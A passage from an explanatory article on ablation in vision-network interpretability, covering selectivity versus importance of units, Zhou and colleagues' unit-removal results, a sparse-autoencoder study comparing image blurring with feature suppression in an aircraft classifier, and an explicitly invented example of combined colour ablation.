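where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the category that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over the others. A unit that averages 6 for buses and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then switched off one feature map at a time and measured how much the network's error grew.

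In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, more selective maps tended to be less important, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. The researchers switched maps off by setting them to zero, because fixing them at their average activity did more damage. The choice of replacement value therefore matters inside a network, as it does for masked pixels. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing object-selective units improved classification.

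Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, because a 23-point loss in one of 365 categories lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

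Across units, selectivity did predict the largest loss in any single category. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a highly selective unit can matter a lot for a few categories and very little for the average across categories.

Redundancy complicates both results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing one unit may have little effect if others carry the same information, and that removing units cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. The networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases learning it impaired them.

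Removing groups of units deals with some of the redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most for a category, accuracy on that category fell by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* similarly switches off all the units that respond selectively to a category, such as faces, in several layers at once.

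### Blurring aircraft and suppressing features

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, altered both the input images and the internal activity of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last convolutional stage divides each picture into 49 positions and describes each position with 768 numbers. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few features from a set of 8,192. Some features responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings.

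Sharma chose eight features and, for each, the 50 image patches that activated it most. One test blurred the patch, or a block of up to 3 × 3 patches around it. The other left the image unchanged and set the feature to zero, either at that position or everywhere. The controls were random regions of the same image and random features. The table shows the average drop in the network's raw score for the correct family and the share of answers that changed.

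| Alteration | Score drop: target | Score drop: random | Changed answers: target | Changed answers: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Block of patches blurred | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Feature suppressed at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Feature suppressed everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Both methods lowered the score more than their controls did, but blurring the larger block lowered it about 46 times as much as suppressing the feature everywhere, and suppression never changed an answer. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over many features and positions. Blurring the landing gear disturbs every feature that responds to that part of the picture, while suppression removes only one of 8,192 features and leaves any similar ones in place.

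The comparison was therefore uneven, and its results don't contradict each other. The random regions are also an imperfect control. Some may have contained mostly sky, so part of the difference between 22.0% and 4.5% could come from blurring an aircraft rather than its background. The effect also varied between features. Blurring the larger block changed 54% of answers for a feature that responded mainly to the fairings under the wings, but only 4% for one that responded to the landing gear of Boeing 737s.

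An experimenter could link the methods more closely by blurring the landing gear and then restoring the feature's original value inside the network, as in activation patching. If the network then gave the correct answer again, the feature would have carried the evidence that the blur removed. Several features might carry the same evidence, so the experimenter could restore groups of features as well as single ones.

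### Altering the image and the network together

Image ablation can show that a network needs colour without showing where it processes colour. Unit ablation can show that some units matter without showing what they contribute. Testing both alterations separately and together can connect the two, as in these invented results:

| | Colour images | Grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90% | 60% |
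| Colour-opponent units switched off | 65% | 59% |
| As many other units switched off | 88% | 58% |

If switching off the colour-opponent units lowers performance by 25 points on colour images but only 1 point on grey ones, that would be good evidence that the network's use of colour depends on those units. A loss of 25 points on both kinds of image would suggest general damage instead. Vogelsang and colleagues came close to this design when they removed first-layer filters and tested their networks on both colour and grey photographs.

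Even such a clear result would not show how the network uses colour. A unit that subtracts green from red could help it identify a berry as red or find the berry's outline against a leaf. Both uses would produce the same four accuracies for the intact network and the one without colour-opponent units. Swapping the colour channels might help distinguish the two uses, because a swap changes the berry's colour but leaves a colour difference at its edge. However, the unit might not respond to the new difference.

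Switching units off also creates patterns of activity that later layers never received in training. This is the internal counterpart of distribution shift, and it could account for some of the 25 points. Switching off other units as a control helps only if it disturbs the later layers about as much.
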